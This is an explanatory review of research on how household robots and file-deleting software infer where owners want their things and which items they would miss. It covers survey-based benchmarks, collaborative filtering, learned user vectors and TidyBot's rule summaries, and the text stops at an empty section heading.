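# How household robots and software agents infer which possessions their owners value

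## Where a thing belongs and whether its owner would miss it

Household robots that tidy rooms and software agents that sort or delete files handle other people's belongings, rarely with complete instructions. They have to infer, usually from very little evidence, what the owner would want done with each item. Robotics researchers have studied this mainly as a problem of putting objects in the right place. Software that can delete files must instead predict which items the owner would not regret losing.

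Where a thing belongs and whether its owner would miss it are separate questions. A desk might hold a mug, a receipt, a child's drawing and a phone charger. The mug goes in a kitchen cupboard, and most owners could replace it cheaply. The charger goes in a drawer or stays near the socket, and an owner who lost it would be annoyed and buy another. The receipt goes in a folder or in the bin, depending on what it is for. The drawing has no obvious place. It could go on the fridge, in a frame or in a box in the attic, but it may be the only thing on the desk that the owner couldn't buy again.

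A placement preference is a person's view of where an object should go. Retention value is how much the owner would lose if an object or file were gone for good, and it depends partly on what else the owner has. Kirk and Sellen (2008), in *On Human Remains*, toured the homes of 11 families and asked them to point out anything of sentimental value. One woman said she would photograph her childhood jigsaws before getting rid of them. Many participants felt that a digital copy of a drawing or a letter could be almost as good as the original, though some insisted that nothing could replace a physical object. A scan of a child's drawing may therefore lower the retention value of the paper original, but it doesn't change where the paper belongs.

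An object's place in the home doesn't always indicate whether its owner would miss it. Someone may treasure a drawing that is lying on the floor and not care about a receipt filed in a labeled folder. The families in Kirk and Sellen's study kept cherished things in boxes and what the researchers call "semi-hidden places", including beach stones, feathers and engine parts from a first motorbike. In a similar study, *Family Memories in the Home* (Petrelli and Whittaker, 2010), 17 people chose and explained 169 objects. Artworks made up 28% of the choices and photographs only 16%; young children's art and craft alone made up 9%. These shares may differ in other homes, because the researchers deliberately recruited middle-class families with children, whom they expected to be keen collectors. Their finding that ordinary household objects can serve as mementos is probably safer to generalize.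 For example, a visitor may not know that a chair has been in the family for generations.

Tidy storage is also weak evidence that an owner values something. Petrelli and Whittaker's review of earlier research on office papers and email describes people who build up large collections "just in case", find it hard to delete anything and put off the decision. In the journal version of their study, Kirk and Sellen separate the things people choose to keep from the things they accumulate. A folder of receipts could be either. Knowing the type of object helps little, too. California Humanities, in its advice on personal archives, points out that a receipt for an heirloom cookie jar means more than a receipt for old car repairs.

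### Rearrangement and its goal

The robotics literature treats tidying as a form of rearrangement, the task of moving objects until a physical environment reaches a specified state. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) defined the task this way and proposed it as a common test for embodied AI, the field that studies agents acting in physical or simulated spaces. The goal can be specified by object poses (the position and orientation of each object), by images, or by a description in language. The agent can also experience the room in its finished state and restore it later. Some other benchmarks define the goal with predicates, which are logical conditions such as "the plate is on the table".

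All of these forms require somebody to specify in advance what the finished room should look like. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) describe earlier systems in which a person pointed to a destination or supplied a target layout for every object, and they call this "tedious and impractical" for a robot that should work on its own. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) make the more general point that a designer has to specify both what a robot should do and the much larger set of things it should not do. People easily forget the second part because the world around them already satisfies it. For example, an owner who asks for a clear desk will seldom think to add that the robot should keep the drawing.

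In other tasks the agent has to infer the goal state. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) puts a simulated robot in an untidy house without telling it which objects are out of place. The robot has to find them and choose better locations, and the researchers score it against people's judgments of where things belong. Wu and colleagues also have the robot infer the goal, but they want it to match where one particular person keeps things. One owner keeps shirts in a drawer, another on a shelf and a third in a closet, so a rule averaged over many homes will be wrong for some homes.

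Inferring the goal saves the owner from writing instructions, but the question is still where each object goes. Giving every object a place in the goal state also requires that every object still exist when the work is over. A receptacle is a place where an object can be put, such as a drawer, shelf or bin. Dropping a receipt into a bin takes the same movements as dropping it into a drawer, but the owner cannot undo the choice once the bin has been emptied. Kant and colleagues avoid this problem by defining receptacles more narrowly, as flat horizontal surfaces on furniture and appliances, so their robot cannot throw anything out.

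Some robotics scenarios do involve deciding what to keep. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) contains thousands of synthetic household scenes in which a robot must choose between actions that serve different human values. In one scene, the robot is clearing a storage area, with bins for donation and disposal, while the owner has stopped over an open box of mementos. The dataset labels each candidate action with the value it prioritizes, such as privacy or safety, so researchers can measure which values a model favors. It does not test whether a model can tell which mementos the owner would miss.

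### Five kinds of evidence

Systems that infer an owner's wishes use five kinds of evidence: what most people do, a few of the owner's own choices, the object's condition, the state people left things in, and the owner's answers to questions. Researchers developed most of these methods to decide where objects belong, and the methods vary a good deal in how well they indicate whether an owner would want to keep something.

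Information about what most people do is the easiest to obtain, because it requires nothing from the owner. It gives the system a commonsense prior, meaning a guess about what most people would want, formed before the system knows anything about this owner. Developers can build the prior by surveying many people or take it from a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to generate text, which has also learned a lot about household habits. Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, argue that such a prior can guide a robot when the owner has given no input, and can reduce what the owner has to specify later. The prior is probably enough for the mug and the charger. For the drawing, the system can use it to infer that parents often keep their children's pictures, but not to identify the one picture in a stack of forty that this parent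 would be sorry to lose.

A few choices by this owner are more personal, but the system has to generalize from them to objects the owner has never mentioned. Wu and colleagues have an LLM summarize the choices as a rule. If yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and dark shirts go in the closet, the rule might be that light-colored clothes go in the drawer.

Another method represents each item as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. Suppose a system represents a mug as (0.9, 0.1), a teacup as (0.8, 0.2) and a charger as (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, is about 0.99 for the mug and the teacup and about 0.22 for the mug and the charger. A system that has seen the owner put the mug in a cupboard will try the cupboard for the teacup. Real embeddings are longer. *Abstention-Aware Personalized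 Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) uses 32 numbers for each object and learns them from a few earlier arrangements by the same user.

The method works as far as the embeddings capture what matters to the owner. If the system labels both slips of paper only as "receipt", the heirloom and the car repair slip get the same embedding, and the system will treat one the way the owner treated the other. Placement can also mean different things in different homes. Collin and Ayub mention owners who display the things they love and hide the rest. In such a home, a place on the shelf is good evidence of retention value. In the homes that Kirk and Sellen toured, treasured things also sat in boxes, so a system that assumed hidden things mattered less would have badly misjudged them.

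The right action can depend on an object's condition as well as its category. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, a robot should leave a cup on a messy surface if it is clean and empty, wash it if it has dried residue inside, and throw it away if it is chipped or cracked. They also describe a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car, which most people would leave intact because somebody evidently took trouble to build it. Condition comes closer to retention value than most placement evidence does, since it bears directly on whether a thing is still worth having. But it is still a judgment about usefulness or effort, so a robot that relies on it would treat a cracked mug from a dead grandparent like any other cracked mug.

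The state in which people left things is a less obvious source of evidence about what they value. Researchers usually infer preferences from what people do, such as the rewards they specify, how they carry out a task, which options they choose, and how they rate them. Shah and colleagues also use the condition of the room when the robot arrives. If a person has been walking around a room and a fragile vase there is still intact, that person probably took care to avoid it. A basket of apples near a tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked. The inference depends on people having already shaped the room to suit themselves. That is a better assumption for an unbroken vase than for a desk that needs tidying, where only some things are where the owner wants them.

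Asking the owner can settle what other evidence leaves open, but it takes the owner's time. Collin and Ayub describe APRICOT, an earlier system that asks users questions when their preferences are ambiguous, and object that this may not be feasible in real homes. Kwon and colleagues consider asking burdensome but accept that a robot may have to do it when common sense is not enough. Owners may also change their minds. Petrelli and Whittaker's participants initially saw their digital mementos as less valuable than their physical ones, then reconsidered. An agent that had asked them only once, early on, might have taken their first answer as permission to delete the digital mementos.

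### Counting the mistakes

Research on object placement often reports accuracy. Wu and colleagues, for example, divide the number of objects put in the correct receptacle by the total number of objects, so every object counts the same. A robot that deals correctly with a mug, a receipt and a charger but throws away a drawing scores three out of four, the same as a robot that saves the drawing and only puts the charger in the wrong drawer.

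For systems that pick out some items from many, such as misplaced objects or files to delete, two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged items that the system was right to flag. Recall is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag. If the owner of a folder of 100 files wouldn't miss 20 of them, a program that flags 10 files for deletion, including 8 of those 20, has a precision of 80% (8 out of 10) and a recall of 40% (8 out of 20). It also flags 2 files the owner wants. A program that flags 40 files, including all 20 unwanted ones, raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 50%, because it also flags 20 files the owner wants.

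A system can also abstain, or leave an item alone. Abstaining whenever it is unsure tends to raise its precision and lower its recall. If a robot that only moves things wrongly flags an item, the owner may have to walk to another cupboard, but a wrong deletion can be permanent.

Both measures also depend on whether the program is scored on finding files to delete or files to keep. The cautious program above flags 10 files for deletion and leaves 90 in place, 78 of which the owner wants. If its developers score it on finding files to keep, precision becomes 78 out of 90, about 87%, and recall becomes 78 out of 80, or 97.5%, even though the program makes the same mistakes, including the two wanted files it would delete.

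## Learning from many households where things usually go

A robot new to a home has no record of its owner's habits, but its developers may have data on how other people arrange their things. They can average the data, so that the robot puts a salt shaker where most people would. Or they can look for people whose habits resemble the owner's and have the robot copy them. The second method requires at least a few of the owner's own choices, but it can work better when people disagree about where things go.

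### Averaging a survey

For Housekeep, Kant and colleagues recruited 372 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted all the room's receptacles into three groups: those where people would leave the object in an untidy house, those where it would go after tidying, and those where it was unlikely ever to be. Participants also ranked the receptacles in the first two groups from best to worst. The researchers combined 268 object categories with 17 types of room and collected ten answers for each combination, which took participants 1,633 hours. The dataset covers 1,799 objects and 105 rooms.

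A majority of the ten people decides how each receptacle is labeled for an object. For example, the top cabinet is a correct place for a salt shaker if at least six people put it in the tidy group, and a salt shaker on the kitchen table is misplaced if at least six put the table in the untidy group. A receptacle gets neither label if people split five to five. Each test has 7 to 10 objects in a simulated house, 3 to 5 of them misplaced.

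The people who gave these labels disagreed a lot. Kant and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. After the researchers set aside the two answers in every ten that agreed least with the rest, about 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which they consider good enough for a benchmark. People tended to agree about tools, sports equipment and stationery, and differed more about fruit, medicine and packaged food.

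They also ran an idealized agent that knew all the labels and put every object in a correct place. On average, only about 65% of the annotators had endorsed the place it chose. An owner who agreed with the other 35% would find things in the wrong place, even though the robot had made no mistakes by the benchmark's standard.

The actual robot has to predict the labels. It uses RoBERTa, an early language model, and splits the prediction into two parts:

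P(receptacle, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(receptacle | object, room)

If the model gives a lunch box a 0.6 chance of belonging in the kitchen, and a 0.5 chance of belonging in the top cabinet if it is in the kitchen, that cabinet scores 0.3. To get these probabilities, the researchers turn the names of objects, rooms and receptacles into embeddings. They then train a small network on the survey answers, so that "lunch box in kitchen" ends up close to the receptacle that people ranked highest. If an object is somewhere that scores below a cutoff, the robot treats it as misplaced and carries it to the best-scoring receptacle it has found so far.

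Most of the common sense in this system seems to come from the survey. Kant and colleagues tested how well the model ranked the receptacles in a room for kinds of objects it had not seen in training. A perfect ranking, with every correct receptacle above every incorrect one, would score 1. The trained model scored 0.81 and a random ranking 0.46. RoBERTa without the survey training scored 0.42 when it had to fill in the blank in a sentence about where people usually put the object. But the trained model was only slightly better than chance at picking the room (0.65 against 0.59), partly because most objects have an acceptable place in several rooms.

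The full robot put 30% of objects from familiar categories and 23% of objects from unfamiliar ones in a correct place. It got everything right in about 1% of episodes. When the researchers gave it a complete map of the house and its contents, it placed 44% of familiar and 32% of unfamiliar objects correctly, so part of the problem was finding things. An episode also needs about four moves on average, so errors accumulate. A robot that gets each move right 44% of the time will get four in a row right about 4% of the time (0.44⁴ ≈ 0.04), which matches the rate the researchers observed for familiar objects.

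In about a quarter of the sampled episodes in one house, the robot came across every misplaced object but moved none of them because it did not recognize them as misplaced, which lowers recall. In other episodes it moved objects that were already in the right place, which lowers precision.

Newer language models still have trouble guessing the survey's answers. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) reused Housekeep's data to test several LLMs on the choices of a composite "user", built from the annotators' most frequent answers. Each choice had eight possible receptacles, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The LLMs picked the preferred receptacle 28% of the time with no information about the user, 35.5% when they first summarized some example choices as rules, as TidyBot does, and 47.8% with the paper's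 own method, which asks the user questions. These figures probably understate the models' common sense, because several of the eight receptacles may have been reasonable in each case. But they suggest that general knowledge of homes often fails to single out one place, even when the "owner" is as typical as possible.

### Learning from furnished rooms

In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) based their idea of a tidy home on virtual rooms instead of a survey. They used furnished houses in the AI2THOR simulator and treated each object's original location as its proper place, so TIDEE learns from where the simulator's designers put things. To create a mess, they moved objects to random spots and dropped them or pushed them in a random direction.

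TIDEE moves through an unfamiliar room and classifies each object as in or out of place. It uses the object's appearance in the camera image and generates short descriptions of the object's location, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa." A language model called BERT converts the descriptions into an embedding, which a classifier combines with the visual information. On the stricter of two tests, the combined classifier had an average precision of 39 out of 100 for finding out-of-place objects, compared with 37 for the visual information alone and 17 for the descriptions alone. The descriptions alone scored 85 when the researchers supplied the true position and identity of every object, so TIDEE's main difficulty was evidently identifying and locating objects accurately.

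To find a new location, TIDEE uses two graphs, which are networks of objects joined by links that record relations such as "next to" and "supported by". One graph holds objects from five training houses, and the other holds what TIDEE has seen in the current room. TIDEE links objects of the same category across the two graphs and connects the misplaced object to everything in the room. A neural network then passes information along the links and scores each type of receptacle. If the remote control most likely belongs on a coffee table but TIDEE has not yet seen one, another network predicts where in the room a coffee table is likely to be.

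Because an object can have several good places, Sarch and colleagues asked people to compare two placements of the same object and choose the more plausible one. People preferred TIDEE's choice to a randomly chosen receptacle 65% of the time, where 50% would have meant the two were equally good. They preferred it only 54% of the time to a much simpler rule, which puts each object on the receptacle most common for its category. The graph captures details this rule misses (the researchers mention tall lamps that stand on the floor and short ones that go beside the bed). Against the designers' original placements, people chose TIDEE's 34% of the time.

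An owner can also correct TIDEE in words. Alarm clocks in the simulator often stand on desks, and in three test rooms TIDEE initially estimated about a 10% chance that a clock on a desk was out of place. After brief extra training on a sentence that labeled this arrangement as wrong, its estimates rose to between 62% and 76%. One sentence could override what TIDEE had learned from its training houses, at least for alarm clocks.

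In a later comparison, TIDEE outscored a system built on a much more capable language model. In *HELPER-X*, Sarch, Somani and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 plan the tidying from only three examples of the task, and gave it the objects that TIDEE's detector had flagged. TIDEE moved an average of 2.7 misplaced objects per room, and the better of two HELPER-X versions moved 2.2. This count is a weak measure of common sense because it includes any misplaced object the robot moved, wherever the robot put it. A robot that chose receptacles at random scored 2.0.

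A second measure, energy, does account for where things end up. It compares the finished room with statistics on which objects sit on which receptacles across AI2THOR's tidy rooms, and a lower score is better. TIDEE scored 64.9%, HELPER-X 83.4% and the random robot 95.5%, though TIDEE took longer, about 438 steps against 334. The researchers attribute TIDEE's advantage to its training on rooms from the same simulator. GPT-4 might choose a place that most households would accept and still score poorly because AI2THOR's designers rarely used it. The result is therefore better evidence that it helps to learn the habits of the particular homes a robot will work in than that TIDEE has better judgment in general.

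Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that the random mess is a further limitation. People often leave things out for a reason. A book may lie open on the bed because somebody is halfway through it, or a letter may stay on the table because somebody has to answer it. If a simulator places the book there at random, its position doesn't reflect what anyone cares about, so a robot trained on such rooms can't learn when to leave a mess alone.

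### Matching an owner to similar people

An average is least useful when people fall into distinct groups. Some people keep sugar with the tea and others keep it with the flour, and a robot that puts it somewhere in between will satisfy neither group. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) organized shelves using collaborative filtering, the method Netflix applies to films. It predicts how one person would rate something from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

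Their method starts with pairs of objects, because homes have different shelves and a rule about "the second shelf" would not carry over. A rating of 1 means that a person wants the two objects on the same shelf, and 0 means that they want them apart. The researchers put the ratings in a table with a row for each pair and a column for each person. Most cells are empty, since nobody rates every pair. The method fills them with this formula:

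r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here r̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted rating of pair i by person j, and μ is the average of all known ratings. The term bᵢ is higher for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and bⱼ is higher for people who tend to group more things together. The last term represents individual taste. Each pair has a short list of numbers sᵢ, each person has a list tⱼ of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Researchers call this a factorization because, after the average and the b terms are subtracted, it approximates one large table of ratings as the product of two much smaller tables. The numbers in the lists have no meaning assigned in advance. The computer sets them, along with the b terms, to minimize the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty on large values, which is there to reduce overfitting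 to noise.

In an invented example, Ana keeps tea, coffee and sugar on one shelf and flour on another. Ben keeps tea with coffee, and sugar with flour. Carla keeps tea with coffee and has sugar on a separate shelf, and the robot has to put away her flour.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea and coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tea and sugar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee and sugar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tea and flour | 0 | 0 | ? |
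| coffee and flour | 0 | 0 | ? |
| sugar and flour | 0 | 1 | ? |

The 15 known ratings add up to 6, so μ is 0.4. One number per person is enough to describe taste here. Without the penalty, the model fits the known ratings exactly if Ana's number is 1, Ben's and Carla's are both −1, and every bⱼ is 0. Carla gets the same number as Ben because she also keeps sugar away from the tea and coffee. For sugar and flour, bᵢ is 0.1 and sᵢ is −0.5, so Carla's predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + (−0.5 × −1) = 1. For tea and flour, bᵢ is −0.4 and sᵢ is 0, so her predicted rating is 0, as it is for coffee and flour. A robot that averaged Ana's and Ben's ratings would have predicted 0.5 for sugar and flour, which doesn't indicate whether Carla would keep them together.

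The last step uses the predicted ratings to assign objects to shelves. The method draws a graph in which each object is a point and each predicted rating is the strength of a link, then divides the objects into groups so that the total strength of the links cut is as low as possible. For Carla, the only strong links join tea to coffee and sugar to flour, so the robot uses two shelves and keeps both pairs together. Real ratings often conflict. For example, someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce, but not rice next to tomato sauce. Finding the best division is then generally very slow, so Abdo and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering, which also estimates how many shelves the person would want.

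The test used 37,597 ratings from 1,284 people, who answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether they wanted two groceries kept together. The ratings covered 179 pairs. The robot was given up to 20 of a person's ratings and predicted the rest by collaborative filtering. Its average F-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for predicting each pair's average rating. With 12 known ratings, collaborative filtering found 49% of the pairs that people wanted together. Averaging found 19%, because a pair's average rating is seldom a clear "yes" when people disagree about it.

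However, the two methods made the worst kind of error, predicting "yes" for a "no" or the reverse, almost equally often (2.5% of predictions with collaborative filtering and 2.6% with averaging). Most of the improvement came from cases where averaging had confused a "maybe" with a definite answer. That is a real gain for groceries, but a program that deletes files could treat "maybe" as a reason to abstain, so the vagueness of the average would do less harm there than these F-scores imply.

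The method gave mixed results on whole shelves. Fifteen people arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves, and the researchers removed some items and had the system put them back. It put 19% on the wrong shelf when one item was missing and 41% when ten were missing, compared with 36% and 54% for averaging. Averaging did better when 12 items were missing, which left only five as evidence. The researchers also asked 15 other people to put items back on shelves that strangers had arranged. They misplaced 7% of items when they had two to put back and 33% when they had ten, so the task is hard for people too. In a trial with a real robot, the system could see 15 objects already on the shelves and chose the right shelf for 82% of the objects.

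Looking at the shelves saves the owner from answering questions, but it assumes the shelves are in order. Collin and Ayub object that earlier methods typically assume this, while real homes may already contain misplaced objects. If Carla's sugar is on its own shelf only because a guest left it there, the robot will match her to the wrong people. People are also inconsistent about their own preferences. When Abdo and colleagues built arrangements from 16 people's actual ratings, without predicting any, only five accepted the result unchanged.

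The same formula could in principle predict retention value. Researchers would ask people whether they would mind losing an object, and bⱼ would distinguish someone who keeps everything from someone who throws most things out. But collaborative filtering depends on many people rating the same things, as over a thousand people can do for tea. Nobody outside the family has an opinion on a particular child's drawing. For groceries that no one had rated, Abdo and colleagues used product categories from online stores, so that a robot could treat salt much like pepper. This worked nearly as well as having ratings (an F-score of 0.61), although it failed for bread and candy because the stores' categories did not connect them to anything else on the list. Store categories would also be of little help in predicting whether a family would mind losing a child's drawing.

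### Learned user vectors

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, extended the matching approach from shelves to exact positions, such as where each thing goes on a desk or a dining table. Their system, NeatNet, compresses a person's arrangement of a scene into a short list of numbers, the user vector. A second part of the network predicts the position of each object from that vector, and training minimizes the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Because the vector is too short to store every position, it has to encode habits that affect many objects at once, such as arranging things for left-handed use. People with similar habits end up with similar vectors, so NeatNet can use data from similar people when it predicts where a new owner would put things.

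NeatNet also uses embeddings of the objects' names, so it can place an object that wasn't in the training scenes. For example, it can place a pencil if it has learned where people put a pen.

The NeatNet study collected arrangements from 75 people in an online simulator, trained the network on those from 67 of them and asked the other 8 to rate the results from 0 to 10. When NeatNet had to restore a tidy scene it had already seen from the same person, its arrangements averaged 8.8. With the user vector set to zero, so that the network had no information about the person, the average fell to 3.6. Putting each object at its average position across all the training users scored 2.7. One problem with averaging is that if a left-hander and a right-hander put a cup on opposite sides of a plate, the average position is somewhere in the middle of the plate.

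Less of the improvement comes from knowing the person's taste than these figures suggest. Another method that ignored individual taste, but learned how objects are usually positioned relative to one another, averaged 7.4 on the dining table and the desk, where NeatNet averaged 9.0. People were therefore fairly happy with arrangements that weren't tailored to them. Copying the person's own example scored 8.5 across all the scenes, almost as high as NeatNet, so a robot that has already seen a room tidy can do nearly as well by restoring what it saw. User vectors are mainly useful for new objects and new rooms, where the robot has no example to copy.

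### Where tidying benchmarks stand now

These systems are now mostly of historical interest. Robots can run on general-purpose models that follow written instructions, and benchmark designers have started to supply an owner's preferences in writing. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reconstructs a real home in simulation, generates 50 layouts from it and tests robots in four open-ended situations, including tidying a room. The robot gets a "household memory", a text that describes people's preferences, routines and where they store things. For tidying, the text specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. The robot still has to look around, work out which objects need attention and move them. In one example it returns a book, a cap, a remote control, a notebook, a wallet and a glasses case to their places, throws away a used cup and recycles a can.

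Scores are low. The researchers give partial credit for each task and report the total as a percentage of the maximum. On tidying, a robot controlled by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra scored 17.4%, and 20.7% after ten rounds in which it could improve its own control programs. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored 9.5%, and Google's Antigravity with Gemini 4 Argon scored 6.0%. The two robot-control models that the researchers tested in detail without one of these agents scored below 2%.

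Physical control explains much of this. Of the problems Mao and colleagues identified in the three agents' attempts, 82% were movements that the robot could not make or did not complete. In a separate test, the robot only had to touch the object that fit a written description of what somebody wanted. Antigravity chose correctly 80% of the time, but Codex did so only 38% of the time, so applying a stated preference can also be difficult.

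Kant and colleagues designed Housekeep to test whether a robot could work out where things belong. In RobotAgentBench, Mao and colleagues give the robot that information in a written household memory and test whether it can act on it. This is realistic for owners who are willing to write such a memory, but no memory will list everything in the house, and it is most likely to omit things its author never thought needed a rule. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), another recent benchmark, also states preferences in language. They cover how a robot should move, which strategy it should use and what a particular user likes. By design, they never change the goal of the task, so a preference can affect how the robot carries a mug but not whether the owner gets to keep it.

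None of these tests scores retention value:

| Work | What earns a good score |
|---|---|
| Housekeep, by Kant and colleagues | Putting objects where most annotators would |
| TIDEE, by Sarch and colleagues | Placements that people find plausible |
| The tidying test in HELPER-X | Moving misplaced objects, and matching the simulator's tidy rooms |
| Shelf sorting, by Abdo and colleagues | Grouping objects as this person would |
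| NeatNet, by Kapelyukh and Johns | An arrangement that this person considers tidy |
| RobotAgentBench, by Mao and colleagues | Completing tasks according to the household memory |
| *LIBERO-PeRM* | Doing a fixed task in the way the user prefers |

RobotAgentBench comes closest, because its robots do throw things away, but it defines waste by category. In one test, clean empty glass containers, metal cookie tins, dry cardboard and newspapers are all recyclable, with no exception for a tin that somebody has kept for thirty years. The scoring also doesn't account for how bad a loss would be. Because a robot gets partial credit for reaching and handling the right object, one that picks up a wallet and drops it in the trash could score higher than one that never touches it.

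Adding a question about loss to a survey like Housekeep's would not solve the problem, because the objects in the survey had never belonged to anyone. Kant and colleagues took them from collections of 3D models, many of them scans of products for sale, and told participants to imagine each one clean and fresh. Participants could have judged whether people in general would miss a lunch box, but not whether an owner would miss a particular one. A benchmark for retention value would need real owners to judge their own possessions.

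## TidyBot: turning a few placements into a rule

Collaborative filtering and NeatNet need data from many other people before they can predict anything about a new owner. TidyBot, which Wu and colleagues built, needs only a few examples of where the owner puts things, because the LLM that turns them into a rule already has the general knowledge.

### From shirts and socks to a rule

In the paper's main example, an owner puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. Wu and colleagues write these choices as a short program that lists the objects and receptacles, then gives one pick-and-place command for each object. The program ends with an unfinished comment that begins with "Summary", which the LLM completes: "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet." The researchers chose code because LLMs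 are trained on a lot of it and a program can easily read the answer. The prompt also includes three worked examples to show the model what a good summary looks like.

A second prompt contains the summary, the receptacles and some new objects. Given black socks, a white shirt, navy socks and a beige shirt, the LLM assigns both pairs of socks to the closet and both shirts to the drawer. This prompt leaves out the original four placements, so the LLM can't use any details about them that the summary omits.

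The summary also makes it easier for the robot to identify objects. The robot uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text and needs a list of labels to choose from. The LLM extracts the nouns from the summary, here "light-colored clothing" and "dark-colored clothing", and CLIP picks the one that best fits the camera image, so the robot only has to recognize a beige shirt as light-colored clothing. On 222 images from the robot's camera, CLIP chose correctly 95.5% of the time with labels from the summaries, 70.7% with the names of all the objects in the scenario, and 52.3% with the names of all the objects in the study.

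The short list of labels is a problem for objects the owner didn't mention, because CLIP always picks one of the labels, even when none fits. On their project page, Wu and colleagues show a set of rules that sends plastic utensils to the coffee table, plastic bags to a storage box, cans to the recycling bin, and paper napkins and paper towels to the trash can. If a child's drawing were on the floor of that room, CLIP would probably give it the paper label, and the robot would throw it away.

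### The benchmark

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on text alone before trying them on a robot. Their benchmark has 96 scenarios, 24 each for living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, with two example placements and two new objects for each receptacle. That makes 672 examples and 672 new placements to predict. A prediction is correct if it matches the one receptacle the benchmark lists for the object, and the final score is the average across scenarios.

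The 96 scenarios contain 672 new objects, or 7 per scenario, which implies an average of 3.5 receptacles. Random guessing would therefore be right about 29% of the time. The true figure could be as high as 35%, because each scenario counts equally and guessing works better when there are only two receptacles.

| Method | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Random guessing (estimate) | 29–35% |
| LLM with common sense only | 45.6% |
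| WordNet | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 77.8% |
| LLM with the examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| CLIP embeddings | 83.7% |
| LLM with its own summary | 91.2% |
| LLM with a human-written summary | 97.5% |

Using common sense alone, the LLM chose sensible places, but often not the ones the owner used. WordNet and the two embedding methods put each new object wherever the most similar example went. WordNet, a hand-built map of how words relate, lacked 694 of the benchmark's objects, so the researchers had to match those to the nearest entry by hand.

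The most important comparison is between the LLM with and without a summary, since the model and the examples are the same. Writing a summary first cut the error rate from 21.5% to 8.8%. In the clothing example, the LLM without a summary put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet. It had apparently sorted by type of garment, which fits three of the owner's four placements but not the yellow shirt in the drawer. This suggests that a model is more likely to account for such an exception if it has to write down a rule first.

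Human-written summaries did better still, even though the same LLM applied them, so most of TidyBot's remaining mistakes came from writing the wrong rule rather than misapplying a good one. The high score also indicates that the owners in the test were unusually systematic, since one sentence could account for 97.5% of an owner's placements.

TidyBot also got only 91.8% of the example objects right, even though the owner had stated where each of them goes. Its summaries had lost some of what the owner said. A robot could avoid these errors by storing the examples and checking them before it applies the rule. This precaution seems essential for software that deletes files, because a general rule should never override an owner's explicit decision to keep a file.

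### Which rules the LLM found

The scenarios sort objects in five ways, and many combine more than one:

| Sorting criterion | Example | Scenarios | Examples only | CLIP embeddings | LLM summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Clothes here, toys there | 86 | 80.1% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Attribute | Plastic here, metal there | 27 | 72.7% | 79.8% | 85.6% |
| Function | Winter clothes here, summer clothes there | 24 | 75.7% | 85.5% | 93.9% |
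| Subcategory | Shirts here, other clothes there | 31 | 77.0% | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| Multiple categories | Books and toys together | 17 | 81.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |

Summaries helped most when the owner sorted by function, beating the bare examples by 18 percentage points. Things with different functions can look and sound alike. For example, the embedding method sometimes stored dress pants with sweatpants when the owner was separating formal clothes from casual ones.

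TidyBot had the most difficulty with attributes. An embedding reflects many kinds of similarity at once, and an object's weight may barely affect it. An LLM can name the attribute that matters, but only if the object's name is enough to infer it. From the name "cast-iron pan", it can infer that the pan is heavy, but not that it belonged to the owner's grandmother.

The results also depended on the model. Wu and colleagues mainly used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from 2022. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored 84.1% on the example objects but only 75.7% on new ones. The older model was more likely to write a summary that just listed the examples. A summary such as "Put yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer" is accurate but doesn't cover a beige shirt. Even text-davinci-003 sometimes made this mistake. It also sometimes merged receptacles, so that "top drawer" and "bottom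 drawer" both became "drawers" and the robot couldn't tell which one to use.

PaLM, a Google model of the same period, scored slightly higher than text-davinci-003 on common sense (49.6% against 45.6%) but only 75.7% with summaries. Knowing where people usually keep things is evidently a different skill from working out one person's system.

A summary that is too narrow would do less harm in a program that deletes files. Suppose an owner has deleted two blurry photos and an old installer. A summary that lists only those three files gives the program no reason to delete anything else, so it misses other unwanted files but the owner loses nothing. "Delete photos and installers" also fits those deletions, but could lead the program to delete every photo on the drive. TidyBot's benchmark penalizes summaries that are too narrow and rewards models for generalizing broadly.

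### People's judgments and the robot trials

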